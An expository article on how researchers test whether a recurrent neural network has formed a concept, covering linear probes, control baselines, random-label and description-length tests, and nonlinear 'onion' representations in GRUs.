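# Detecting when a recurrent neural network has formed a concept

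## What it means to say that a recurrent network has formed a concept

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one step at a time and feeds its internal state back in at each step. Like any neural network, it is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training tunes those weights on examples until the outputs are right. Researchers call the internal state the hidden state. It is a list of numbers, perhaps twenty in a very small network, and no programmer assigns a meaning to any of them.

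One way to find out what the numbers in a network's hidden state stand for is to choose a concept that a person would recognise, such as the number of items seen so far or the direction an agent is travelling, and look for it there. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this concept-based interpretability and contrast it with reverse engineering, which starts from the parts of a network and tries to work out what each part does. Researchers often summarise a concept-based finding as "the network has formed the concept of X". That sentence has several meanings, and good evidence for one can be no evidence for another.

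### A single state that carries the past

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, write the recurrent design as two equations:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), x(t))

output = g(h(t+1))

Here x(t) is the input and h(t) is the hidden state at step t. The function f combines the two into a new hidden state, and g turns the new state into an output, usually a prediction of the next input. Both functions stay the same throughout a run, and only the state changes. Two popular choices of f, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), contain gates, which are learned controls over how much of the old state is kept at each step and how much new information replaces it. An LSTM splits its state into two lists, a hidden state and a cell state, which Grant and colleagues joined for their analyses.

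The transformer, the design behind most large language models, has no recurrent state. It takes all the inputs so far at every step, so its output is f(x(1), …, x(t)), and it can recompute what it needs each time. The small transformers that Grant and colleagues trained did this.

Their task makes a good running example. Psychologists had used a version of it with people whose language lacks explicit number words. The network reads a start marker, then between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens (a token is one symbol in the sequence), then a trigger token. It must then produce the same number of response tokens, followed by an end marker. After two demonstration tokens, the trial is correct only if the network produces two response tokens and then the end marker. In one version, there are three kinds of demonstration token, mixed at random, but only one kind of response token. The network is trained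 only to predict the next token, and no label gives the number. The experimenters also kept the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training to test whether the networks could still handle them.

A programmer could solve this with two variables, a count and a phase. The program would add one to the count at each demonstration token, flip the phase at the trigger, subtract one from the count at each response, and end when the count reaches zero. Another programmer might keep two counts, one for demonstrations and one for responses, and end the program when they match. Training does not require the network to use either method.

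Suppose a recurrent network solves the task, and the trigger comes after three items in one run and after four in another. From the trigger onwards, both runs receive the same inputs for three responses, but then one must end and the other must continue. The functions f and g are also the same in both runs, so only the hidden state at the trigger can account for the difference. A recurrent network that gets all twenty quantities right must therefore have at least twenty distinguishable hidden states at that moment. Researchers study the hidden state in this way because everything the network remembers must pass through it. A transformer has no equivalent bottleneck, because it can still access the demonstration tokens and need not store the count between steps.

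The argument does not show how the network arranges those states. The state after three tokens of one kind might be quite unlike the state after three mixed tokens. The network might represent twenty quantities as twenty unrelated patterns or as positions along a single scale. Most of the interesting questions about concepts concern this arrangement.

### What counts as a concept

The field's working definition of a concept is minimal. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) defines concepts as "user-defined functions on network input". It studies DeepMind's game-playing program, whose network is not recurrent. One of its concepts returns 1 if the side to move has both its bishops and 0 otherwise; others return a real number, such as a score for how freely the pieces can move. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*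 (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and defines concepts as mappings from input states to a fixed set of classes. For example, "the number of empty targets" maps each board to one, two, three or four.

For a recurrent network, the definition must be broader because the current input rarely determines a concept's value. In the counting task, the latest token can be the same after three items as after nine, but the count depends on everything the network has read so far. Some of the Sokoban concepts also depend on what the network does later. So a concept here is a rule that maps situations to classes or values, where a situation may include the past and sometimes the future.

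A rule of this kind gives the correct values against which the researcher checks the hidden state, but it doesn't show whether any network computes them. The researcher also has to choose which function to check for, and this choice is easy to overlook. The number of items shown so far and the number of responses still required are different functions of the sequence, but they are equal at every step up to the trigger, so data from the demonstration phase alone cannot show which one the hidden state holds.

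According to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023), concepts have two roles. A concept sorts things into those that fall under it and those that do not, and it enables whoever has it to do something. For example, a child who has learned addition can answer moderately difficult sums that she has never met before. The thin definition, a mapping from situations to values, covers only the sorting.

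### Formed in training, or formed during a run

"Formation" is ambiguous too. In one sense, a concept forms during training, when changes to the weights give rise to a new internal representation. Researchers can estimate when this happened by examining checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in training. McGrath and colleagues did this for AlphaZero and plotted when in training, and at what depth in the network, each concept became readable.

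In the other sense, the network forms a representation within a single run, while its weights stay fixed. A trained counting network, for example, can represent "seven" only when the seventh item in a sequence arrives. Bush and colleagues describe plans for moving boxes that form this way. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, make the same distinction for a transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Training gave the network the ability to represent whether a square is empty or whose disc is on it, and during a game the network updates its representation of the board with each move.

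"The concept emerges at step 40" could refer to a training step or to a time step within a sequence, and graphs of the two can look much alike. The two kinds of emergence are fairly independent. A network may have learned to count during training and still lose count during one long sequence.

### Four claims of rising strength

With the concept and the sense of "formed" both fixed, four claims remain for a researcher to make.

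| Claim | What it says of the counting network | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A simple probe can recover the count from the hidden state | Accuracy on fresh sequences, well above a control baseline |
| Abstract | The count keeps the same form whatever the items are and wherever they fall | Accuracy of the probe on kinds of sequence left out of its training |
| Used | The count governs when the network stops | A deliberate change to the count in the hidden state, after which the network stops when the new count predicts |
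| Explanatory | On this run the network stopped after seven responses because its state held seven | The same kind of change on this very run, with other routes to the output excluded |

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict the concept from the hidden state while the network stays fixed. Its score means little without a control baseline, the same measurement made where the concept should be absent. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that probes can do well by memorising which word carries which label. Control tasks with random labels are designed to expose this. McGrath and colleagues also ran their regressions on the raw chess position. A network can only lose information about its input or make it easier to extract, much as decrypting a photograph makes it visible without adding to it.

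The bottleneck argument has already shown that, if the counting network solves the task, its state at the trigger determines the count. A successful probe also shows that the state encodes the count in a simple form. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes between information and usable format. For example, the signal leaving the retina carries information about which object is in view, but a simple decoder could read that information only after further processing.

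If a probe predicts from activity at one layer of a language model whether the model will refuse a request, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) accepts the claim that refusal is decodable at that layer, but not the claim that "the model represents refusal here". Many computer scientists would accept the second claim too, because they use "representation" for any internal state that carries information, a usage that Baker and colleagues treat as legitimate for some purposes. The two groups can therefore agree on all of an experiment's results and still describe them differently.

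Testing for abstraction means ruling out other explanations for the probe's success. During the demonstration phase, the count and the number of elapsed steps rise together, so a probe that seems to detect seven items may be detecting seven steps. Grant and colleagues built a variant of the task that separates the two by scattering filler tokens among the demonstration tokens, though they used it for their transformers. The general remedy is to train the probe on some kinds of situation and test it on others, such as sequences made from a kind of item it never saw. Beckmann and Queloz give an example from a large language model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One internal feature became active for the Golden Gate Bridge across differently worded descriptions, several languages and photographs. The feature could still have represented bridges or famous landmarks in general, but it activated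 most strongly only for this bridge, which made the narrower reading much more plausible.

None of this shows that the network uses the concept. Baker and colleagues point out that a state can carry highly relevant information in a convenient format and still have no effect on behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports such a case in transformers that count objects in images. In the last layer, probes read the count very well from the parts of the network that correspond to the objects, yet replacing the activity there with activity from another image left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, but replacing the activity changed the answer.

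The claims increase in strength, but a network can meet a later one without meeting those before it. A network may use a representation that a simple probe misses. It may also use a count that is not abstract, if it keeps a separate tally for each kind of item. Each claim therefore needs its own test, and passing a later test does not make up for a missing earlier one.

The claim that a concept caused a particular output is the hardest to support, and it is the one most people want when they ask why a system did something. An intervention that works on average over many inputs shows that the concept matters in general, but something else may have produced the output on a given run. Beckmann and Queloz describe how language models often reach an answer by several mechanisms at once. When Claude 3.5 completes a sentence about the sport that Michael Jordan plays, one pathway responds to words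 like "plays" and favours sports in general, including football, while a second responds to the name and favours basketball. A counting network could in principle also use two mechanisms, a count and a rough estimate of elapsed time, which would usually lead it to stop at the same point.

Joshi and colleagues call such claims about single cases "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". That seems too pessimistic for a small recurrent network. An experimenter can restart a run from the same state as often as needed, which is impossible with a patient in a medical trial, and see directly whether an edit changes the output. It is still hard to know what the edit changed. If count and elapsed time always moved together in the data used to locate "the count", the edit may have altered both.

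This claim is most useful for explaining errors. According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a pattern of activity represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Suppose a network gives six responses to seven items. Either its state represented six at the trigger, meaning it had miscounted, or its state represented seven and an error occurred during the responses. These faults need different repairs. A correlation between states and counts isn't enough to tell which fault occurred in this run, but a researcher can tell from the count represented in the state if they have shown that the network uses it.

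### Whether the pattern deserves the name

Some philosophers would hesitate to use the word "concept" even for a network that passed every test. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, starts from the view that having a concept means having certain abilities and requires neither consciousness nor mental states. The difficulty comes from a distinction, which goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, between the things that fall under a concept and the concept's meaning. Methods for finding concepts in networks rely on sets of examples, and a set of examples is compatible with many meanings. In Räz's example, part of an image network becomes active over pictures of aircraft. That part may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars, which a person then interprets as "airplane".

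Räz adds a second worry, borrowed from the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen. An automatic method picks the best match from a list of candidate concepts, but that match may still be wrong because the list may not include the right concept.

The counting task shows that this problem is practical as well as philosophical. Suppose a linear probe reads "responses still owed" from the hidden state with perfect accuracy. The network may store that number, or it may equally well store separate tallies of items shown and responses given, with the probe computing the difference. We can't tell which from the examples alone.

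Räz does not conclude that the search is hopeless, and recommends combining methods that fail in different ways and building artificial data in which the intermediate concepts are labeled. The counting task largely provides such data, because its designers control everything that varies. Interventions rule out further candidate explanations, since a network with two tallies should respond differently to some edits than a network with one, but they will not leave only one candidate. Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence can only identify a class of hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart, and Grant and colleagues decline to distinguish between programs that behave identically under every intervention. Räz is therefore right that some interpretation is always needed, but if the remaining candidates all predict the same behavior under any edit, it is hard to see what difference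 choosing the wrong one would make.

Beckmann and Queloz credit language models with a kind of understanding, which they divide into three tiers. The lowest, conceptual understanding, consists of forming features that unify the many appearances of a thing. The second is a grasp of how things stand, which includes both stored facts and representations that are updated as things change, such as the current state of an Othello board. The highest is a grasp of a principle that replaces many separate facts. Their main example of the highest tier is a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113, which is like addition on a clock face with 113 hours. The transformer first memorised its training examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to answer new sums correctly by treating numbers as angles and adding the rotations.

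Under this scheme, "the network has formed a concept" is a modest claim. A hidden state that tracks the count would belong partly to the middle tier, since it is a running record of the situation. Whether the network has the principle of counting is a separate question, and the quantities left out of training bear on it. During training the network passes through fourteen items on the way to fifteen, but it never receives a trigger after exactly fourteen, so a table of memorised answers would have no entry for that case.

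Beckmann and Queloz agree with Räz more than their tones suggest. All three accept that networks learn some features that match no human concept, and that a label needs more support than a set of examples it happens to fit. They disagree about how freely to use mental vocabulary once the test results are in.

Whether the network's internal state counts as a concept matters very little for most experimental purposes. The four claims can be tested without settling the question, and Baker and colleagues concede that even they may not share a single definition of representation. The word does affect what people expect, though. Anyone told that a network has the concept of number will expect it to treat seven as more than six, or to count something other than the tokens it was trained on. The matching task trains neither ability. Freiesleben reports that the philosopher Florian Boge calls this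 kind of limited internal state a "functional concept proxy", meaning that it plays the role of a concept in certain contexts but lacks a concept's connections to other concepts. A researcher who calls the state a concept is making a testable prediction about tasks the network has not yet faced.

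## Stating the concept and reading it from the hidden state

"Readable" is the easiest of the four claims to test. A researcher writes the concept as a rule that labels every step of a run, records the hidden states, trains a probe on some of the runs to predict the labels from the hidden states, and scores it on the rest. The probe can score well even if the network never learned the concept, so most of the effort goes into the labels, the data and the baselines rather than the probe.

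### Writing the concept as labels

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) worked out this method on arithmetic in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*. They trained GRUs with hidden states of only 15 numbers to read expressions one symbol at a time, including brackets, and give the answer. They then described two ways a network might do this. A recursive solver works out each bracket separately and stores the partial results until it needs them. A cumulative solver keeps a running total of the whole expression so far, plus a "mode" that determines whether to add or subtract the next number.

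Both solvers reach the same answer but hold different intermediate values. In "five minus ((two minus three) plus seven)", a recursive solver that has just read "three" holds −1, the value of the bracket it is working on. A cumulative solver holds 6, because it has subtracted two from five and then added three. Each method gives a target number for every symbol, and a probe can be trained to predict either set of targets from the hidden state. Across 5,000 expressions of nine numbers each, the probe's predictions correlated with the cumulative targets at 0.95 and with the recursive targets at 0.52.

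Testing two rules on the same states made this result much more informative than a single high score. The cumulative rule fit better, but imperfectly. Its targets jump and then stay level, while the probe's predictions drifted a little at every symbol, and the fit was poor for expressions whose brackets nest to the right. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the GRU only approximates the cumulative method.

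If a concept is defined precisely enough to program, a program can label far more data than a person could. In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) had a program label half a million positions for each concept, such as being in check or having more pieces than the opponent. Writing the program also requires decisions that a verbal definition leaves open, such as whether "items so far" in the counting network includes the item that has just arrived. A mistake in that decision can go unnoticed, because a probe can read "count minus one" as easily as "count".

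### Choosing the states and separating the runs

A recurrent network with several layers has a hidden state in each layer, and an LSTM also has a cell state in each, so the researcher must choose which state to read and at which step. In *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, Koppula, Sim and Chin (2018) trained a separate decoder for each layer and each distance into the past to recover the character the network had read that many steps earlier. In character-level language models, recall fell steadily with distance, and in four-layer networks it also fell from the first layer to the last. A probe's failure at one layer and one step is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the information.

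The hidden state usually changes only a little from one step to the next, so if a researcher splits individual states at random into training and test sets, nearly every test state will have a near-copy in the training set. A probe can then do well by recognising the run and remembering its label. This risk is greatest when the label stays the same throughout a run. Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping all the states from a run in the same set.

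Even that may not be enough. In the version of the counting task with three kinds of demonstration token, there are only three different sequences of one item and nine of two. A trained network produces exactly the same hidden states each time it reads the same sequence, so separate runs can be identical, and the researcher should split by distinct sequence instead. Hammersborg and Strümke kept only a random tenth of the positions from each batch of games, which leaves fewer near-copies but does not by itself prevent two positions from one game from ending up on opposite sides of the split. The test for abstraction is stricter still, because it leaves out whole kinds of situation.

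### The linear probe

For a concept with K classes, a linear probe gives each class k a list of weights w_k, one for each number in the hidden state h, and a constant b_k. It computes:

z_k = w_k·h + b_k

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The score z_k, known as a logit, is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. The second line turns the K scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the weights and constants to reduce the loss, averaged over N examples:

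loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(correct class of example i)

The loss is zero if the probe always gives the correct class a probability of one, and log K if it spreads its probability evenly over the K classes. For a concept with a numerical value, a regression predicts the value as w·h + b instead. Researchers often add a penalty on large weights, which pushes the probe to rely on few of the numbers in h.

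For a counting network with 20 numbers in its hidden state and 20 quantities, the probe has 420 adjustable numbers. If the network stores the count as a position s along a single scale, the probe can separate the quantities with the scores z_k = k·s − k²/2, which are highest for the whole number k nearest to s. But the probe could almost always separate the quantities if the network stored each one as an unrelated pattern of 20 numbers too, so perfect accuracy cannot show which arrangement the network uses.

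The probe is this simple because, as Hupkes and colleagues put it, it should read out information and not perform complex computations itself. If a hidden state stored only the list of tokens, a sufficiently powerful probe could count them itself, so its success wouldn't show that the network had counted them. A linear probe does miss concepts that the network stores nonlinearly, and detecting those requires other methods.

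### Labels that depend on what happens later

A label can also describe the future. The researcher lets a run finish, then labels the earlier states with what the network did later. The state at step 10 might get the label "turned left at step 15". If a probe can predict the turn from that state, the state carries information about an action that the network has not yet taken. Researchers can therefore use such labels to test for plans and expectations, which no sensor reading or input token records.

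A linear probe should have some success at predicting a network's next action from its hidden state, even if the network has no plan. The action depends on the network's state and coming inputs, and in predictable surroundings the present largely determines both. For example, an agent in a corridor will probably walk along it, and anyone who saw the corridor could predict this without looking inside the agent. A probe would be evidence of a plan if it predicted the action from the hidden state better than a similar probe could from the current input. The researcher must also decide whether to label states with what the network will do or with what it ought to do. These labels differ only when the network makes a mistake, so only mistakes can show whether the probe has found a plan or a correct reading of the situation.

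In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) used future labels on LSTM agents that navigate simulated houses without sight. They trained a decoder to predict from the agent's hidden state where the agent would be some steps later, relative to its current position. They compared it with a decoder that received hidden states from a different journey. The real decoder did better at ten steps ahead but lost its advantage further ahead, largely because it failed to predict when the agent would turn back. Wijmans and colleagues point out that an agent trained to arrive quickly would not take a path if it knew it would have to retrace it. The decoder's failure therefore suggests that the agent did not expect to turn back.

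### When one class dominates

Concepts about future actions often have imbalanced classes. Suppose a concept has five classes, one for each of the four directions in which a box might next leave a square and one for "never leaves", and 95% of cases are "never leaves". A probe that always guesses "never leaves" would be 95% accurate without using any information from the hidden state.

Macro F1 is a score that exposes this. For each class, precision is the share of the probe's guesses of that class that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. F1 combines them:

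F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The probe that always predicts the dominant class has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 1 on that class, which gives an F1 of about 0.97. Its F1 is zero on the other four classes, so its macro F1 is 0.97 divided by five, or about 0.19. Bush and colleagues use macro F1 for their Sokoban probes.

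Another solution is to balance the data. Hammersborg and Strümke collected 250,000 positions with each concept and 250,000 without, and rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores zero. This fairly tests whether the two classes can be separated, but it exaggerates how well the probe would detect a rare concept in practice. Suppose a probe is right 95% of the time on each class, and the concept is present in 1% of real steps. In 10,000 steps, it will flag 95 of the 100 true cases and 495 of the others, so only about one flag in six will be correct.

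### Baselines from the input and from untrained networks

The simplest baseline is the same probe trained on the raw input. It identifies concepts that were already readable before the network processed the input. For instance, the blind agents receive their current position and heading as input at every step, so finding the current position in the hidden state would show only that the input had reached it. Past and future positions are therefore more interesting. For a recurrent network, a researcher may also want to give the baseline probe the last few inputs together, because a concept that depends only on recent inputs is much less demanding than one that depends on the whole run.

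However, a probe on the hidden state can beat a raw-input baseline even when the network hasn't learned the concept. Almost any network, even one with random weights, makes some properties of its input easier for a linear probe to read. In a recurrent network, random weights also mix earlier inputs into the state, which retains traces of them for a while. Probing an untrained copy of the network helps separate these effects from what the network learned in training. Hammersborg and Strümke found that on a six-by-six board, two of their four chess concepts were already readable when training began. They suggest that connections that skip some of the layers had preserved this information.

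*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a statistical test for deciding whether a trained network is sufficiently better than an untrained one. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Researchers can make the same mistake when probing a network. If they try 40 combinations of layer and step, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, they should expect two false alarms.

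The proposed test runs the whole analysis again on B networks with randomised weights, and computes:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If three random networks out of 100 match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is about 0.01.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to BERT, a transformer language model. Probes for whether a film review is positive or negative beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish BERT from its randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed only in the middle layers. A probe can fail the test even when the information is present, because much of it is already in the representations of individual words and random layers pass it on. A failure counts against the claim that training the later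 layers made the concept readable.

The choice of what to randomise matters too. In a third experiment, linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small language model, Pythia. The researchers kept the trained word representations and randomised only the layers above them. The word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after the random layers, while the trained layers did clearly better by the end of the network. If the researchers had randomised the word representations too, the comparison could not have shown what the later layers added.

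### Random labels

Comparing the trained network with an untrained one tests whether training mattered. The probe may also be powerful enough to learn the labels itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs that read each sentence in both directions. They gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part-of-speech tag, so that "dog" might always be tagged as a verb. These tags have no grammatical pattern, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They call this a control task, and they define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

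A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points, so most of the larger probe's capacity had only helped it memorise.

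Suppose we probe two networks for a concept with two equally common values. The first probe reaches 92% accuracy on the real labels and 88% on random ones, and the second reaches 85% and 52%. The second result is better evidence for the concept because its probe scores barely above chance on random labels, whereas the first probe could have reached most of its score by memorising. The first network may still hold the concept, perhaps more clearly than the second. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, treats low selectivity as a sign that we cannot tell what the probe has exploited. The sensible response is to try a smaller probe.

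A probe on a recurrent network may predict labels from the position in the run, since some labels are much more common early or late. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this in two transformers, where probes predict whether a state will go on to recover or fail. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link with individual questions. All 50 probes at the layers studied beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

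For a concept that changes from step to step, *Refit the Probe* (2026) creates a control by attaching the complete series of labels from one sequence to another. The labels change realistically over time but belong to the wrong run. For parity, which is whether a running count is odd or even, the control probes' accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while the real probes were at least 99.97% accurate. The experiments covered transformers and Mamba, a newer design with a recurrent state. This control would suit the counting network well.

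Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the fixed random tags in the control task look nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task allows it only one tag, and the best possible solver only memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy measures the probe alone. The same probes were substantially less accurate on the random tags when they were moved from a trained model to a random one, so control accuracy must also depend on how easily each word can be identified from the representation.

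Hewitt and Liang's own results support that second objection but also show why selectivity is still useful. Part-of-speech probes were 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on an untrained LSTM, so accuracy alone shows almost no benefit from training. Selectivity, however, was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. Word identity was harder to read from the trained layer, so a probe there had to rely more on other information to reach similar accuracy. Comparisons with an untrained network and with random labels reveal different errors, so a careful study needs both.

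### Counting the effort as well as the score

A probe's accuracy does not measure how much effort was needed to achieve it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures that effort through a communication task. Two people have the hidden states, but only one has the labels, and she must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. She sends the first small block at log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block. If the probe gives the next correct label probability p, that label takes −log₂ p bits to send, so better predictions need fewer bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all the labels have been sent. The description length is the total number of bits sent.

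A concept with a clear, simple form in the hidden state gives a short message, because the probe learns it from few examples. Random labels give a long one, because the probe can only guess a word's tag until it has memorised it. The length of the message, called the description length, can therefore distinguish real labels from random ones even when accuracy is higher on the random ones. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, a large probe scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random tags. The real tags took 173 kilobits to send and the random ones 302, compared with about 5,100 for sending the tags without any probe. When Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten versions of the probe, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

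The same measure separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In a separate experiment, part-of-speech accuracy on ELMo's first layer was 97.8%, against 95.7% when random weights replaced the trained ones above the word representations. The message lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. The method uses an ordinary probe trained repeatedly on growing portions of the data, which takes little compute for a small recurrent network.

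### Early results on grammar and maps

Researchers began probing recurrent language models because the models handled grammar surprisingly well. In a sentence such as "The keys to the old cabinet are missing", the model must remember the plural subject "keys" while it reads the singular noun "cabinet". Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, studied a two-layer LSTM language model and labelled every word with the number, singular or plural, of the sentence's main verb, which often came later. They trained separate probes on the hidden state, the cell state and the three gates of each layer.

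The upper layer's hidden and cell states gave the best results. Probes on them were about 90% accurate for sentences in which the model gave the correct verb the higher probability, but only 62% and 65% accurate where it favored the wrong one. Giulianelli and colleagues then trained a new probe for each word position and tested it at all the others. Probes from the subject's position worked poorly at later positions, while those from the positions between subject and verb were largely interchangeable. The model seems to encode the number in one form at the subject and in another between the subject and the verb. In the sentences that the model got wrong, the number was already harder to read at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared, so part of the error probably arose there.

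*Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) reports a different pattern in Basque. An LSTM had to supply missing word endings, and probes could largely recover the grammatical information it needed even where it predicted the wrong ending. This suggests that the error arose after the information had entered the state. However, the probes had two hidden layers, so they may have computed some of that information themselves.

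Wijmans and colleagues extended the method from grammar to space by probing blind navigation agents. They rewarded each agent for approaching and reaching a target in a simulated house, and gave it no camera, touch sensor or map. The agent reached the target 95% of the time in houses it had never entered, but almost always failed when its memory was removed. A linear probe on the hidden and cell states detected with 98% accuracy whether the last move had ended in a collision. A probe using only ten of the 3,072 numbers in the agent's memory was 96% accurate. Wijmans and colleagues compare this with the 50% expected from random guessing, but the fairer comparison is the share of moves that end without a collision, because a probe could match it by always answering "no".

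The evidence for maps has a better baseline. A decoder predicted the free floor space near the agent's path from the agent's final memory. Its score was the area where the predicted and true floor space overlapped, divided by the total area the two covered. The average was 32.5%, against 12.5% for a second decoder that used the memory of an untrained agent moved along the same path. The first decoder was a deep network and had learned what houses look like, so when the agent had followed one wall, it often predicted a second wall parallel to it. But both decoders could learn such patterns, so the difference must come from what the trained agent's memory contained.

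For agents with a depth camera, the result depended on the metric. The untrained memory scored higher on overlap (42.9% against 40.1%), but the trained memory scored higher on accuracy averaged equally over free and blocked space (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the experiment gives no convincing evidence either way.

The researchers also gave the blind agent's final memory to a second blind agent, which then made the same journey. The second agent's routes were 85% as efficient as the shortest path, compared with 63% for the first. It cut out detours and sometimes crossed areas that the first had never visited. With an empty memory or one from an untrained agent, efficiency was about 13 points lower. This is more persuasive than a drawing because the second agent could use the information to navigate. But the researchers had trained it to use such memories, so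 it is effectively an elaborate probe. The experiment shows that the first agent's memory held a usable layout of the house, but not whether the first agent used that layout to navigate.

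## Reading concepts that are not simple directions or have no name

When a linear probe fails, the hidden state may lack the concept, or it may hold the concept in a form that no weighted sum of its numbers can pick out. Suppose a network stores the day of the week as seven points evenly spaced around a circle. A linear classifier can identify the day, because a straight line can separate any one point from the other six. But a linear regression on the day's number fits badly, because day 7 lies next to day 1, and a linear probe for whether the number is odd can get at most five of the seven days right, even though the state determines the day exactly.

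Some language models represent the days of the week with circular codes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists these codes among the counterexamples to the strong form of that hypothesis, which holds that networks represent every feature as a direction. The weak form, that they represent some features this way, has much better support. Even a feature stored as a direction may be hard for a linear probe to read. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear storage and linear readability as separate assumptions, and proves that non-linear decoding can achieve more than linear decoding.

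### Position stored as size

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example in a recurrent network. They trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. The hidden states ranged in size from 48 to 1,024 numbers. Networks with 48 numbers repeated 95% of sequences perfectly, networks with 64 repeated 97%, and larger networks repeated all of them. As in the counting task, when the repetition begins, the hidden state must therefore hold the information needed to repeat the symbols.

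Csordás and colleagues first guessed that the network uses a separate set of directions, or subspace, for each position. They tested this by taking the state from one sequence, overwriting the supposed subspace for a position with its contents from another sequence, and letting the network continue. If the guess is right, the network should repeat the first sequence with only the symbol at that position changed. They used a search procedure to find the subspaces that made this work best. It succeeded in the largest networks and failed in the smaller ones. A second guess, that the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring symbols, worked for the mid-sized networks but not the smallest.

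They then looked at the gates. In a large network, different gates shut sharply at different positions, which freezes part of the state each time. In a network with 64 numbers, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. A simplified version of the resulting code is:

h = x(1) + 0.4·x(2) + 0.16·x(3) + …

Here x(j) is the pattern for the symbol at position j. The scales after the first add up to less than 0.67 however long the sequence is, so the first symbol dominates the sum and the output layer outputs it. The network then receives that output as its next input and subtracts the symbol's pattern, which leaves the second symbol dominant. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time. A symbol's pattern has the same direction at every position, and only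 its size encodes the position.

This gives a precise prediction about how to change one symbol:

h′ = h + s(j) ⊙ (e(new) − e(old))

s(j) = gγ^j + βj + b

The list e holds a learned pattern for each symbol, s(j) is a learned scale for position j, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The GRU stays fixed. The table gives the share of trials in which the edited network produced exactly the predicted sequence.

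| Numbers in the hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a subspace for one position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Swap subspaces for pairs of symbols | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion edit | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

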